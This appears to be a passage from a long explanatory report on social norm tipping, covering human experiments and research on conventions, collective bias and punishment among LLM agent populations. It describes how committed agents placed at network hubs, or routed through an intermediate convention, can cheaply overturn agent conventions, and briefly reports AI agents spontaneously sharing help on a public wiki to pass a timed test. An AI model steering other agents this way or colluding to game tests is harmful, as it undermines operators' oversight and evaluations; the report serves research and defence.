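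An example with invented numbers shows how gradual pressure can end such a system abruptly. Out of 100 firms, five never bribe. For each of the others, bribing brings in extra contracts worth 10 points times the share of firms that bribe, because corrupt firms shut honest ones out of their deals. When 95 firms bribe, the extra contracts are worth 9.5 points. The bribes cost 5 points at first, and officials demand 0.1 more each year.

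The bribes demanded rise steadily throughout, but for 45 years no firm stops paying them, because they still gain from bribing. Once the bribes exceed 9.5 points, some firms stop. This reduces the advantage of bribing for the remaining firms, so they stop too, and the number of corrupt firms falls suddenly.

Lowering the demands again would not immediately bring corruption back. Once all firms are honest, a lone briber gains almost nothing, so no one would have a reason to start until bribes were nearly free. At the same level of pressure, corruption can therefore be widespread or absent, depending on the system's history.

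### Tipping a convention with 25 per cent

Tipping points are hard to locate in historical cases, because nobody can rerun events with a different number of dissenters. Damon Centola and colleagues therefore created ten online communities for an experiment they published in 2018. According to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, members saw a picture of a person's face and had to agree on a name for it. The communities were alike in size and pattern of connections, but the researchers varied how many activists then tried to establish a different name.

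According to Andrighetto and Vriens, activists always succeeded when they made up at least 25 per cent of the community and never when they made up less. The boundary is an estimate because there were only ten communities, but it is clearly well below a majority.

This is surprising, because somebody who only wants to match a random partner should wait until at least half of the others have switched. One explanation is that people judge from a few recent encounters. If 25 per cent of partners use the new name, a person who remembers five encounters has a 10 per cent chance of having heard it in most of them. Anyone who has will switch, which makes the new name more common and leads others to switch. If activists make up 10 per cent, the chance is less than 1 per cent, and occasional converts soon switch back.

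### Predicting which groups will change

No one in Centola's communities had a reason to prefer one name to another. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler gave people a growing reason to abandon a norm. They divided 1,020 participants into 54 groups, usually of 20. In each period, participants met a random partner and chose blue or green.

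At first everyone earned more by choosing blue. In each later period, each person had some chance of coming to prefer green, so eventually everyone would earn more if the whole group switched. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group had chosen the other colour, so the first to switch paid the most. Participants knew how preferences would change, so pluralistic ignorance could not explain it if blue persisted.

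Call the gain from choosing the preferred colour b, the maximum penalty p, and the share of people already choosing green q. If the penalty is proportional to the number choosing the other colour, someone who chooses green can expect to lose p(1 − q)², and someone who chooses blue can expect to lose pq². Green is better once b exceeds the difference, which is p(1 − 2q). This happens when

q > 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

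The right-hand side is the *tipping threshold*, the point at which people should switch even if they expect to have no influence on others. Some will switch earlier because they think their example will speed up the change. If a person expects to speed it up by γ (gamma) rounds, their own threshold is 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ) × b/p. A person whose threshold is zero or less is willing to go first.

Andreoni and colleagues assumed that γ has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The last column below follows from those figures.

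| Tipping threshold | b/p | Predicted outcome | Share of people willing to go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 0.14 | Blue persists | Almost none |
| 30% | 0.40 | Change to green | 31% |
| 23% | 0.54 | Change to green | 56% |

The researchers predicted that groups would change if their tipping threshold was below 35 per cent, and that the chance of change would fall quickly to zero above it. The 35 per cent figure is the threshold above which too few people are willing to start, not the share of people who must rebel. At a threshold of 35 per cent, about two people in a group of 20 would go first, but at 40 per cent there is only about a 3 per cent chance that even one would.

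Andrighetto and Vriens report that the predictions were correct in 23 of 24 groups. In another condition, participants chose the penalty for a mismatch. They set it too high, which kept the harmful norm in place.

Andreoni and colleagues also found that the people who started change tended to tolerate risk better and dislike conformity more. This broadly fits Bicchieri and Funcke's description of trendsetters.

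Pluralistic ignorance cannot fully explain why bad norms persist. Blue survived at a threshold of 43 per cent without uncertainty about others' preferences, because the penalty for moving first was too large. Smerdon and colleagues found that such uncertainty was crucial in their experiment. The two findings can both be true, since learning what others want helps end a bad norm only if the remaining penalty for moving early is small enough.

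We can be less sure how well these results apply to social norms. The pressure to conform was a deduction from earnings, whereas people who break a social norm may face contempt or a bad conscience. Andrighetto and Vriens note that researchers usually apply tipping models to conventions, without measuring whether expectations, fear of sanctions or new preferences caused the change.

### Why no single percentage holds

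In simulations, the minority needed to tip a convention has ranged from 3 to 40 per cent. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, show how much this figure can change when a modeller alters a few details.

Their ordinary agents stay in one place on a network and adopt whichever of two behaviours has been more common around them, both now and over a number of remembered steps. A committed minority always shows the new behaviour. At each step, a committed agent may swap places with an ordinary neighbour. The table shows how large a minority is needed to bring the new behaviour to half of the population in 100-agent networks, when agents remember five steps and runs last 200 steps.

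| Chance that a committed agent moves in a step | Square grids | Small-world networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32–40% | 28–38% |
| 10% | 12–18% | 12–16% |
| 25% | 11–19% | 8–17% |

Committed agents that stay put can influence only their own neighbours, most of whom also have many neighbours who follow the convention. When committed agents move, several may end up around the same ordinary agent, convert it, and then do the same elsewhere.

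Longer memories raised the threshold, though each further increase in memory had less effect. The threshold rose because a minority's name is less likely to fill most of a longer memory. In the naming experiment, with 25 per cent activists, a person who remembers 15 encounters instead of five has less than a 2 per cent chance of having heard the new name in most of them.

Longer runs lowered the threshold, and in many settings even a small minority eventually won. This is partly due to the model's design. No agent is committed to the old behaviour, so it can disappear for good, while the committed agents always keep the new one alive. If a few agents were equally committed to the old behaviour, the new one could never take over completely.

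The percentages also measure different things. Centola's 25 per cent is the proportion of activists that was enough to overturn a convention, while Andreoni and colleagues' 35 per cent divides groups with different incentives. Shymanski and colleagues count the committed agents themselves towards the half that must show the new behaviour. If committed agents make up 35 per cent of the population, that half is reached when only about 23 per cent of the ordinary agents have changed, and few people would say the convention had ended at that point.

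The claim that a quarter of the population can change any norm is unfounded. An estimate of the share needed has to account for what people gain by changing, how long they remember, whom they meet, how long the minority persists and whether anyone is equally committed to the other side.

### Three routes to collapse

In Axelrod's norms game, a norm collapses after punishment has declined. Norms that rest on expectations can also collapse in three other ways. These look alike if we only count violations, but they differ in what people wanted before the collapse.

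| Route | What most people privately want | What changes their behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed dissent | To be rid of the norm | Learning that others want the same |
| Committed minority | Mainly to match others | Repeatedly meeting people who won't conform |
| Visible violations | To keep the norm, if others do | Seeing that others do not comply |

*Revealed dissent* ends pluralistic ignorance, and a secret ballot can reveal it without anyone openly breaking a norm. Merdes cites research on Israel before the 1992 election. Private opinion was becoming more favourable to returning territory, but people's impression of public opinion hardly changed until the election results showed what voters thought.

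Telling people what others really think may do more to end an unpopular norm in some societies than in others. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, modelled "tight" cultures, which have strict norms, and "loose" cultures, which have flexible ones. They point to sharing accurate information as a practical remedy in loose cultures. Where punishment is severe, learning that others secretly agree may not make it safe to act.

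A *committed minority* can overturn a convention even when nobody secretly dislikes it. The members of Centola's communities had no reason to dislike the name they had agreed on, and they abandoned it because they kept meeting people who used another. The minority has to persist, since activists who gave up after a few failures would only confirm that the old name was the one to use. Committed minorities have also overturned conventions among LLM agents.

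Visible violations can destroy a norm that most people still value, even if the violators aren't promoting a cause. In Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma, players with a sensitivity to the norm of 1 all defect once they see more than 20 per cent of the others defect, while players with a sensitivity of 5 keep cooperating until about 45 per cent have defected.

The students who took money from charities after watching others do so seem to have reacted partly in this way. Bicchieri and Funcke expect events to follow a similar order when a norm breaks down. A few violations slowly lower people's empirical expectations, behaviour then changes in a cascade, and people abandon their normative expectations only after that.

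The right response to a collapse depends on whether violations or revealed dissent caused it. If violations caused it and people still believe in the rule, evidence that others have started complying again could revive the norm. After revealed dissent, such evidence would be hard to find, because few people wanted to comply in the first place.

The difference also matters for campaigns against bad behaviour. Publicising how many officials privately detest bribery could weaken a norm of corruption, but publicising how many take bribes could strengthen it by persuading honest officials that they are alone.

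## Conventions among AI agents: formation, bias and takeover by minorities

The people in Centola's communities settled on names though no one asked them to agree as a group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports the same kind of experiment with LLM agents instead of people.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

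In this version of the naming game, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. In the main experiment, 24 agents chose among ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Before each choice, the prompt showed the agent its last five encounters, with both players' letters and points. The program also shuffled the list every time so no letter benefited from coming first.

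Each agent received a prompt describing a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and had to say which letter Player 1 should pick. The prompt did not mention a population or a change of partners, so an agent had a reason to match its partner but no reason to seek agreement across the whole group.

Agents that guess among ten letters match one time in ten and lose an average of 35 points per encounter. For a while several letters were about equally popular, and then one quickly took over. The study tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Meta's Llama, and this happened with all four models. With every model except the oldest, Llama 2, the agents had a shared convention by population round 15. (In the team's later papers, a population round has as many encounters as there are agents.) Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

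In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a first encounter in which it matched their partner's, and switched to their partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. If agents always did this, no convention could spread. A match changes nothing, and when an agent that plays Q meets one that plays M, they swap letters, so the pair still has one Q and one M. Agreement therefore depends on agents with longer histories, which more often keep their letter after a mismatch. If only one of the two switches, one more agent plays the other's letter.

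Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg suspected that the models had read about coordination games in training and were reproducing the known result. When they showed a model the prompt, it identified a coordination game, recommended repeating any choice that had worked, and predicted rapid convergence.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models whether they were playing against one person or a whole population, and every answer was one person. If the agents had stuck to the first letter that worked, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised script also can't explain why agents abandon an established convention when a minority keeps using another. The reply refutes the idea that the models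 were reproducing an outcome they already knew. The agents may well have learned from their training data to repeat what works, but that rule alone doesn't produce a convention.

### A preference that an empty memory hides

Some of the ten letters won much more often than others, even though all were equally good and each should have won about one run in ten. The most frequent winners differed between models.

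Part of the reason is that individual agents favour some letters. Given the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A from the start, and the group always settled on A. But in the game with Q and M, the populations of all four models also leaned towards one letter, even though the agents' first choices were statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss.

The researchers traced this bias in Llama 3.1 by giving it every likely history of two encounters. The table shows two pairs of mirror-image histories. If the model treated the letters alike, both histories in a pair would have the same percentage.

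| First encounter | Second encounter | Switches to the partner's latest letter |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 84.8% (to M) |
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 45.1% (to Q) |
| Both played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 93.6% (to M) |
| Both played M | Played M, partner played Q | 84.1% (to Q) |

Agents are more likely to switch from Q to M than from M to Q. Across all the likely histories, the share choosing M was 51 per cent in the first encounter, 49 per cent in the second and 56 per cent in the third. From then on, agents match on M more often than on Q, so they play M more. The researchers call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

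They describe this bias as absent from single agents, which is true of an agent with an empty memory, the usual way to test a model for a preference between two letters. But they found the asymmetry by questioning a single model about invented histories, so a test on one agent can reveal it if the tester knows which histories to try. Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, did not cause the bias. It appeared even earlier, by the second encounter, in a version of Llama 3.1 without that training.

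### From one model to ten thousand agents

Querying a language model for every choice is slow, which limits live experiments to small groups. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) instead queried the model once for each history an agent could have and recorded how likely it was to choose each word. With two words and a memory of five encounters, there are only 1,365 possible histories (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024).

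A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score. For two words with scores w₁ and w₂, the probability of the first is

e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T)),

where T is the temperature, a setting that makes choices more random as it rises. If the first word's score is higher by 1, the model chooses it 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5. Once the researchers have these probabilities for all histories, the simulation just looks up each agent's history and draws a word at random. Its results closely matched those of live agents.

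They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese Qwen family, using eleven pairs of socially loaded words. In populations of 24, the group's choice could depart from its members' preferences in three ways, all of which Llama populations showed:

- *Amplified:* agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and the group chose it more often than they did.
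- *Created:* agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but the group favoured "African".
- *Reversed:* agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but the group favoured "gay".

The convention a population settles on depends on the model as much as on the words. Agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi populations settled on "her" and GPT and Llama populations on "his".

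Larger populations were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the results were as follows:

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches can decide the outcome before a slight bias has much effect. If ten neutral agents each pick one of two words, the share choosing the first typically differs from one half by about 16 percentage points. With 1,000 agents, the difference is less than two points, so the bias has almost no random variation to overcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Group size could also reverse the bias. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

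For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation for the share of agents xₖ that have history k:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term is the number of agents that leave history k after a new encounter, and the second is the number that arrive at it. Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i moves to history k after meeting one with history j. The equation is deterministic, so the same starting state always leads to the same end state.

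Under this equation, a population in which every agent uses the same word stays that way if no agent deviates. If the agreement is unstable, a few deviations are enough to drive the population away from it. Usually agreement on the strong word is stable and agreement on the weak word is not. Sometimes both are stable, and the population settles on the strong word because its starting point leads there. For "less" and "more" in Llama populations, neither is stable, and large groups never agree.

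The "misalignment" in the paper's title means a gap between what agents favour individually and what they choose as a group. The researchers do not claim that either word the agents could choose conflicts with human values. The result still matters for safety testing, because a developer who tests one agent, or a group of ten, could wrongly predict what a thousand copies of the same model would choose.

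### One agent in 48, or sixteen in 24

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how well a convention resists a committed minority. They filled every agent's memory with matches on one of two letters, then added agents that always played the other. The whole population switched when the minority was above a critical size, while smaller minorities only kept their own letter in circulation.

The critical mass ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 (one agent out of 48) to a majority of 67 per cent for Llama 2 (16 out of 24). Strong conventions took more committed agents to overturn than weak ones. With Llama 3.1, the population abandoned a weak convention without any committed agents, because it drifted to the strong letter by itself.

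Centola's experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent, and theoretical models give values between 10 and 40 per cent. The wider range for LLM agents is partly due to differences in set-up. The Llama 3 populations had 48 agents with a memory of three encounters, whereas the others had 24 agents with a memory of five. Shorter memories lowered the threshold in the simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, so some of the difference between Llama 3 and Llama 2 may come from the set-up rather than the models. The asymmetry between strong and weak letters is better supported, since it appears within each model under the same conditions.

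### When agents have fixed neighbours

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put the extracted probabilities for the same four models and eleven word pairs on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They compared four types:

| Network | Average links per agent (10,000 agents) |
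|---|---|
| *Fully connected:* everyone can meet everyone | 9,999 |
| *Heterogeneous:* most agents have few links, some hubs have up to 100 | 8.6 |
| *Near-homogeneous:* few agents have many more links than the rest | 4.8 |
| *Random regular:* everyone has exactly four links | 4 |

GPT, Phi and QwQ agents agreed fastest in the fully connected network and more slowly in each network further down the table. With four links each, QwQ agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as in the fully connected network, depending on the word pair. With 16 links each, they took at most 1.8 times as long for any word pair, and with 256 the times differed by at most 5 per cent.

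Much of the delay comes from agents meeting the same partners repeatedly. A few neighbours can settle on one word among themselves while the agents around them settle on the other. When the researchers reshuffled the links before every encounter, keeping each agent's number of links the same, the ten slowest cases needed 45 per cent less time.

Fixed neighbours can also help a population agree. Populations of Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when fully connected, at any of the sizes tested, but always did when each agent had four fixed links. Reshuffling the links eliminated this effect.

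The network rarely changed which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 had the same winner on every network. The two exceptions came from GPT. In populations of 10,000, "she" always beat "he" when every agent was connected to every other, but "he" won 95 per cent of the time when each agent had four links. The reversal became more reliable as the population grew, so it was not due to chance.

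### Hubs are the cheapest place to attack

The researchers then measured critical masses in populations of 10,000. They started from full agreement on one word, placed committed agents in different parts of the network, and looked for the smallest share that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. These are the medians over all models, word pairs and directions of change:

| Position of the committed agents | Heterogeneous network | Near-homogeneous network |
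|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 35% | 15% |

Hubs never required a larger minority than random agents did, and random agents never required a larger one than those with the fewest links.

The number of links each agent has explains the size of the differences. If every link is equally likely to be used, an agent with twice as many links takes part in twice as many encounters. In the heterogeneous network, the best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6. They therefore fill 2.5 × 55/8.6, or about 16 per cent, of all places in encounters. A random 16 per cent of agents fills the same share. The 35 per cent with the fewest links have four or five each and fill about 17 per cent. The same calculation for the near-homogeneous network gives about 13 per cent in all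 three rows.

An attacker typically needs a certain share of the encounters and can reach it with the fewest agents by using hubs. This is only a rule of thumb, because cases vary widely. In 27 of them, at least 95 per cent of the population had to be committed.

Passaro and colleagues point out that such an attack only requires putting ordinary but stubborn agents in well-connected positions, without hacking or deceptive messages. An operator could therefore gain more by checking the few agents that handle most of the traffic than by checking a random sample.

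Networks also affected how many randomly placed agents it took. The table gives medians for the two extreme types of network:

| Model | Convention under attack | Fully connected | Four links each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| | Weak | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 28.8% | 12.8% |
| | Weak | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| | Weak | 23.0% | 7.0% |
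| Llama 3.1 | Strong | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| | Weak | 0.2% | 0.3% |

For most models, a convention looks safer in a test where any agent can meet any other than it would be on a sparse network. A plausible reason is that when each agent has only four neighbours, some will by chance have two or three who are committed. These agents change first and then help to convert the rest.

Llama is the exception. Its strong conventions were harder to overturn on sparse networks, and its speed of agreement followed no consistent order. For three word pairs, the order was the reverse of the other models'. Its weak conventions barely held anywhere. In six of nine pairs, between one and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn them, and agreement on "her" or "short" broke down without any committed agents. Because one of the four models differed from the rest, we can't assume that a fifth would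 follow the majority.

### Taking a detour

Passaro and colleagues allowed only two conventions, so an attacker had only one route. Flint, Aiello and three colleagues examined larger sets in *Indirect tipping* (2026). Passaro and colleagues cite that paper for the point that extra conventions open indirect routes from one equilibrium to another and so change how difficult an attack is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a committed minority must make up 40 per cent of the population to replace convention A with B, 15 per cent to replace A with C, and 10 per cent to replace C with B. A group of 15 per cent could then promote C until everyone used it, and promote B afterwards. Anyone who had tested only A against B would think that establishing B required a minority of 40 per cent, more than twice the size actually needed.

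A population of LLM agents could plausibly move from one convention to another through a third, because the conventions differ so much in strength. If all conventions were equally easy to leave and to enter, this detour would be no easier than a direct switch.

### Longer memories, more dialects

The extracted probabilities also fix the memory at five encounters. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) varied the memory length using live agents. They ran 432 simulations of 1,600 encounters each, in which 16 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose among ten letters for the usual 100 points or minus 50. They used eight networks in which every agent had exactly three neighbours, so there were no hubs. The four networks they call decentralised had short paths between any two agents, while the four they call centralised had tight clusters or longer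 paths.

| Network | Encounters remembered | Encounters until the group settled | Matches at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

A group counted as settled once the number of letters in use stopped changing much, even if its members still used different letters. Longer memories made decentralised groups settle more slowly and centralised groups settle almost five times as fast. The centralised groups settled quickly because each cluster soon filled its members' memories with its own letter, and different clusters kept different letters. In both types of network, longer memories left more letters in use.

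Agents that connected separate parts of a network matched least often, because their neighbours on each side used different letters. A long memory made this worse by keeping more of the conflicting encounters.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two explanations of how agents choose. In *fictitious play*, an agent expects partners to keep choosing as they recently have. In *reinforcement learning*, it favours whatever has earned it the most points. Suppose an agent played M against a partner's Y, then P against P, then P against J. Under fictitious play, Y, P and J are equally attractive because partners chose each of them once. Under reinforcement learning, P is the most attractive because it earned the agent an average of 25 points.

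Fictitious play fitted the agents' choices better at every memory length. This resembles Bicchieri's empirical expectations, since the agents act on what they have seen others do. But they were instructed to work out from their history which letter was most likely to succeed next, so the experiment can't show that they would rely on such expectations without that instruction.

### What people do too

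The standard naming game, which predates LLM agents, helps separate familiar results from new ones. Each agent keeps a list of words, adds any new word it hears, and after a successful exchange keeps only the word that was used. Researchers can give agents a preference for one word, but that preference stays the same whatever the agents remember.

| Result with LLM agents | People and the standard naming game |
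|---|---|
| Randomly paired agents reach a shared convention | Found in both |
| A committed minority can overturn it | Found in both |
| Committed agents have more effect in central positions | Found in the standard game |
| A group amplifies its members' preference | Found in the standard game |
| A group creates a preference or reverses its members' | Not known from the standard game |
| The network changes which word wins, or makes agreement possible | Not observed in people |

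Agents are less certain to reach a shared convention in sparse networks. In an experiment by Centola and Baronchelli, people agreed on a name when anyone could meet anyone, but not in random networks where each person had four links. LLM agents nearly always agreed in such networks, but they had only two words to choose from and up to 100,000 population rounds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's groups, which had ten letters to choose from and 1,600 encounters, often failed to agree.

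### Old models and a reward for matching

The models behind these populations all date from 2025 or earlier, and far more capable ones are now in use. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested 240 of their agents' decisions on two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice about 95 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini about 94 per cent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that the results would hold for other models, because small differences in individual choices can lead whole populations to opposite conventions, as happened with "her" and "his".

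Newer models might also play the game differently if they reason before answering. Flint Ashery and colleagues had agents answer first and give reasons afterwards. A model that reasoned first might infer that its partners keep changing, or might pick the first letter in the alphabet because it predicts that others will too. A whole group could then agree at once, with little history from which a bias could develop.

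Extracted probabilities are a good substitute for live agents only in simple games. With three words instead of two, the number of possible histories rises from 1,365 to 66,430, and with ten it exceeds ten billion. Real agents also exchange messages and may recognise one another. Flint and colleagues tried a version in which agents gave brief reasons for their choices. Groups still developed preferences that their members lacked, and these were stronger in larger groups, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur.

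Every population also consisted of copies of one model. Mixed groups could behave quite differently, since QwQ and Llama populations tend towards opposite words.

The game's most basic limit is that it gives agents points for matching. It can show which convention emerges when agents want to coordinate, but not whether they would want to without the points. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Albore and Garcia, 2026) studies a case with no such reward. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki and began using it to help one another pass a timed test. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and each agent existed for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. The paper uses the wiki's complete record to compare what each agent wrote, including what it called itself, with what it could see beforehand,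 and attributes the agents' collective behaviour to copying.

If agents copy one another even when matching earns them nothing, Axelrod's culture model may describe them better than a coordination game does. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose separate tests for whether the resulting regularities are norms.

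## Cooperation and punishment among AI agents

Agents in the naming game score points by agreeing, so they give up nothing by following the convention. Since 2024, researchers have also put LLM agents into social dilemmas, some taken from the theory of norms, and have often let the agents punish one another.

### Axelrod's traits as words in a prompt

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) turned Axelrod's metanorms game into an exam followed by a discussion. Seven GPT-4 agents each chose between taking a test, worth about 50 points, and cheating, worth about 30 more. The program then announced the scores and who had cheated. Agents took turns to speak, and each could either name the next speaker or punish somebody. Punishing took 90 points from the target and 20 from the punisher.

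Boldness and vengefulness are numbers in Axelrod's program, but here they were written into the prompt as lines such as "Vengefulness: 5 out of 7", with a description of each trait, and the language model had to interpret the scores. In Axelrod's games, an agent defects only if the chance of being seen is lower than its boldness. A boldness of 6 out of 7 couldn't have that meaning here, because everyone always found out about a defection.

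The payoffs are ten times Axelrod's, except that an agent's cheating takes no points from the others. If all seven agents cheat and nobody punishes, each scores about 80 instead of 50, whereas universal defection in Axelrod's game leaves every agent with −16. The exam is therefore not a social dilemma when measured in points.

The researchers set each trait high (5 to 7) or low (1 to 3) and ran each combination ten times, with up to 21 turns of discussion. Agents punished most when both traits were high, but those ten runs differed widely. In two, nobody punished anyone. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheater and another cheater retaliated. In two more, nearly everyone cheated, and agents punished those who had punished cheating, judging that such punishment disrupted order.

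Horiguchi and colleagues call this a kind of metanorm, a rule about punishing. It is the reverse of Axelrod's metanorm, under which agents punish those who let cheats go, and they describe no episodes of Axelrod's kind. The agents' behaviour is closer to that of the Turkana who wanted to punish irresponsible punishers, although the Turkana were defending a rule that protected the group.

In a second experiment, the traits evolved over 40 generations. In each generation, the two top scorers left two copies each, the middle three left one each and the bottom two left none. One random agent then received a new random value for one of its traits. Average boldness and vengefulness ended up fluctuating around the middle of the scale, unlike in either of Axelrod's games. His norms game leads to high boldness and low vengefulness, while his metanorms game leads to low boldness and high vengefulness,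 at least for a long time.

Group size is one likely reason. In a group of seven, a punisher loses 20 points and its target loses 90. The target's loss lowers the average score of the punisher's six rivals by 15, so the punisher falls only slightly behind. Among Axelrod's twenty agents, a punisher loses 2 points while its rivals lose an average of about 0.5. Vengefulness should therefore decay much more slowly in the smaller group. The random new values also pull both averages towards the middle, regardless of selection. The experiment has no comparison in which survivors are chosen at random, so it is weak evidence that moderate agents do best.

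The researchers then replaced the numbers with personality descriptions of about ten words, which the language model rephrased from one generation to the next. In one of five trials, a large share of the agents cheated, while in two others cheats soon disappeared. Axelrod's five short runs of the norms game diverged similarly. In both experiments, the outcome depended on which strategies happened to be present at the start.

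### Punishment at the dinner table

According to Anagnou and Salge, a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson shows that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other consequences. This makes it less odd that a group would punish people for opposing cheating.

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, rebuilt this model with eight agents running Llama 3 70B. The agents ate out in two groups of four and split each bill equally, so whoever ordered the premium meal passed most of the extra expense on to the others. Each agent's prompt assigned it one of four strategies:

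- *Moralist:* order the budget meal, and punish both those who order the premium meal and those who fail to punish.
- *Cooperator-punisher:* order the budget meal, and punish only those who order the premium one.
- *Easy-going cooperator:* order the budget meal and never punish.
- *Reluctant cooperator:* order the premium meal until punished, then always the budget one.

After each dinner, an agent compared its score with that of another agent chosen at random. If the other was ahead by d points, the first agent adopted the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when the other is one point ahead and 95 per cent when it is three ahead.

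The researchers ran six simulations of ten dinners each, combining two starting populations with three punishment settings. In the first, the language model determined how much a punishment took from the punisher and the punished.

| Starting population | Losses not stated | Target loses 3 times as much as punisher | Target loses 6 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moralists, 2 punishers, 1 easy-going, 2 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists and punishers remain | Moralists take over |
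| 2 moralists, 2 punishers, 1 easy-going, 3 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists take over | Moralists and punishers remain |

Cooperation won whenever the prompt stated the losses. It failed when the prompt left them out, probably because the model then chose penalties that were too mild. This result agrees with Boyd and Richerson, and with the metanorms game, in which the norm also collapses when the penalties for bystanders are mild.

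Chance probably determines whether moralists end up alone or alongside punishers. Once nobody defects, the two strategies earn the same, and an agent still copies another with an equal score half the time. Vengefulness drifts in Axelrod's games for the same reason, but mutation can bring defectors back in those games. In these simulations, a strategy that has died out cannot return, so they can't show whether the norm would last.

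The agents always ordered exactly what their strategies required. This is a reassuring sign that the model can follow instructions, but a few lines of ordinary code could have made most of the decisions, since the prompt supplied the strategies and the copying followed a formula. The simulations therefore provide more evidence about Boyd and Richerson's logic than about what LLM agents would do if left to themselves.

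### Refusing to give

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let agents write their own strategies. In their donor game, twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in changing pairs. One agent in each pair, the donor, can give any amount of its units to the other, who receives twice that amount. If every donor always gave everything, agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units.

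No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to return the favour. But the donor sees what share the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what share the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. An agent can therefore build a reputation for generosity and benefit from it with other partners.

The six richest agents survive each game. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, and modify this advice to write strategies of their own. Each model played five runs of ten generations, with these results:

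| Model | Wealth over ten generations | Effect of adding costly punishment | Encounters with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose | Wealth rose further | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Changed little | Wealth fell sharply | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly | Little change | 1.65% |

Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs without punishment. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent in the three successful runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity to succeed. The metanorms game has a similar threshold for vengefulness.

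Refusing to give to a stingy agent punishes it and saves the punisher money, so punishing is much less of a burden than in Axelrod's games. But the next donor may mistake a justified refusal for stinginess unless it knows how the refused agent had behaved. When the researchers shortened the record of past behavior from three rounds to one, cooperation among Claude agents increased less.

In the version with costly punishment, donors could also spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this often, destroying units that later donations could have doubled. Claude agents did it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, which is about four times in the 7,200 encounters across five runs, counting both of the games that agents played in each generation. So few punishments can hardly have made the Claude populations richer. The threat of punishment might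 have, since the prompt warned agents that others could punish them too. Luck could also explain the gain, because the runs varied so much.

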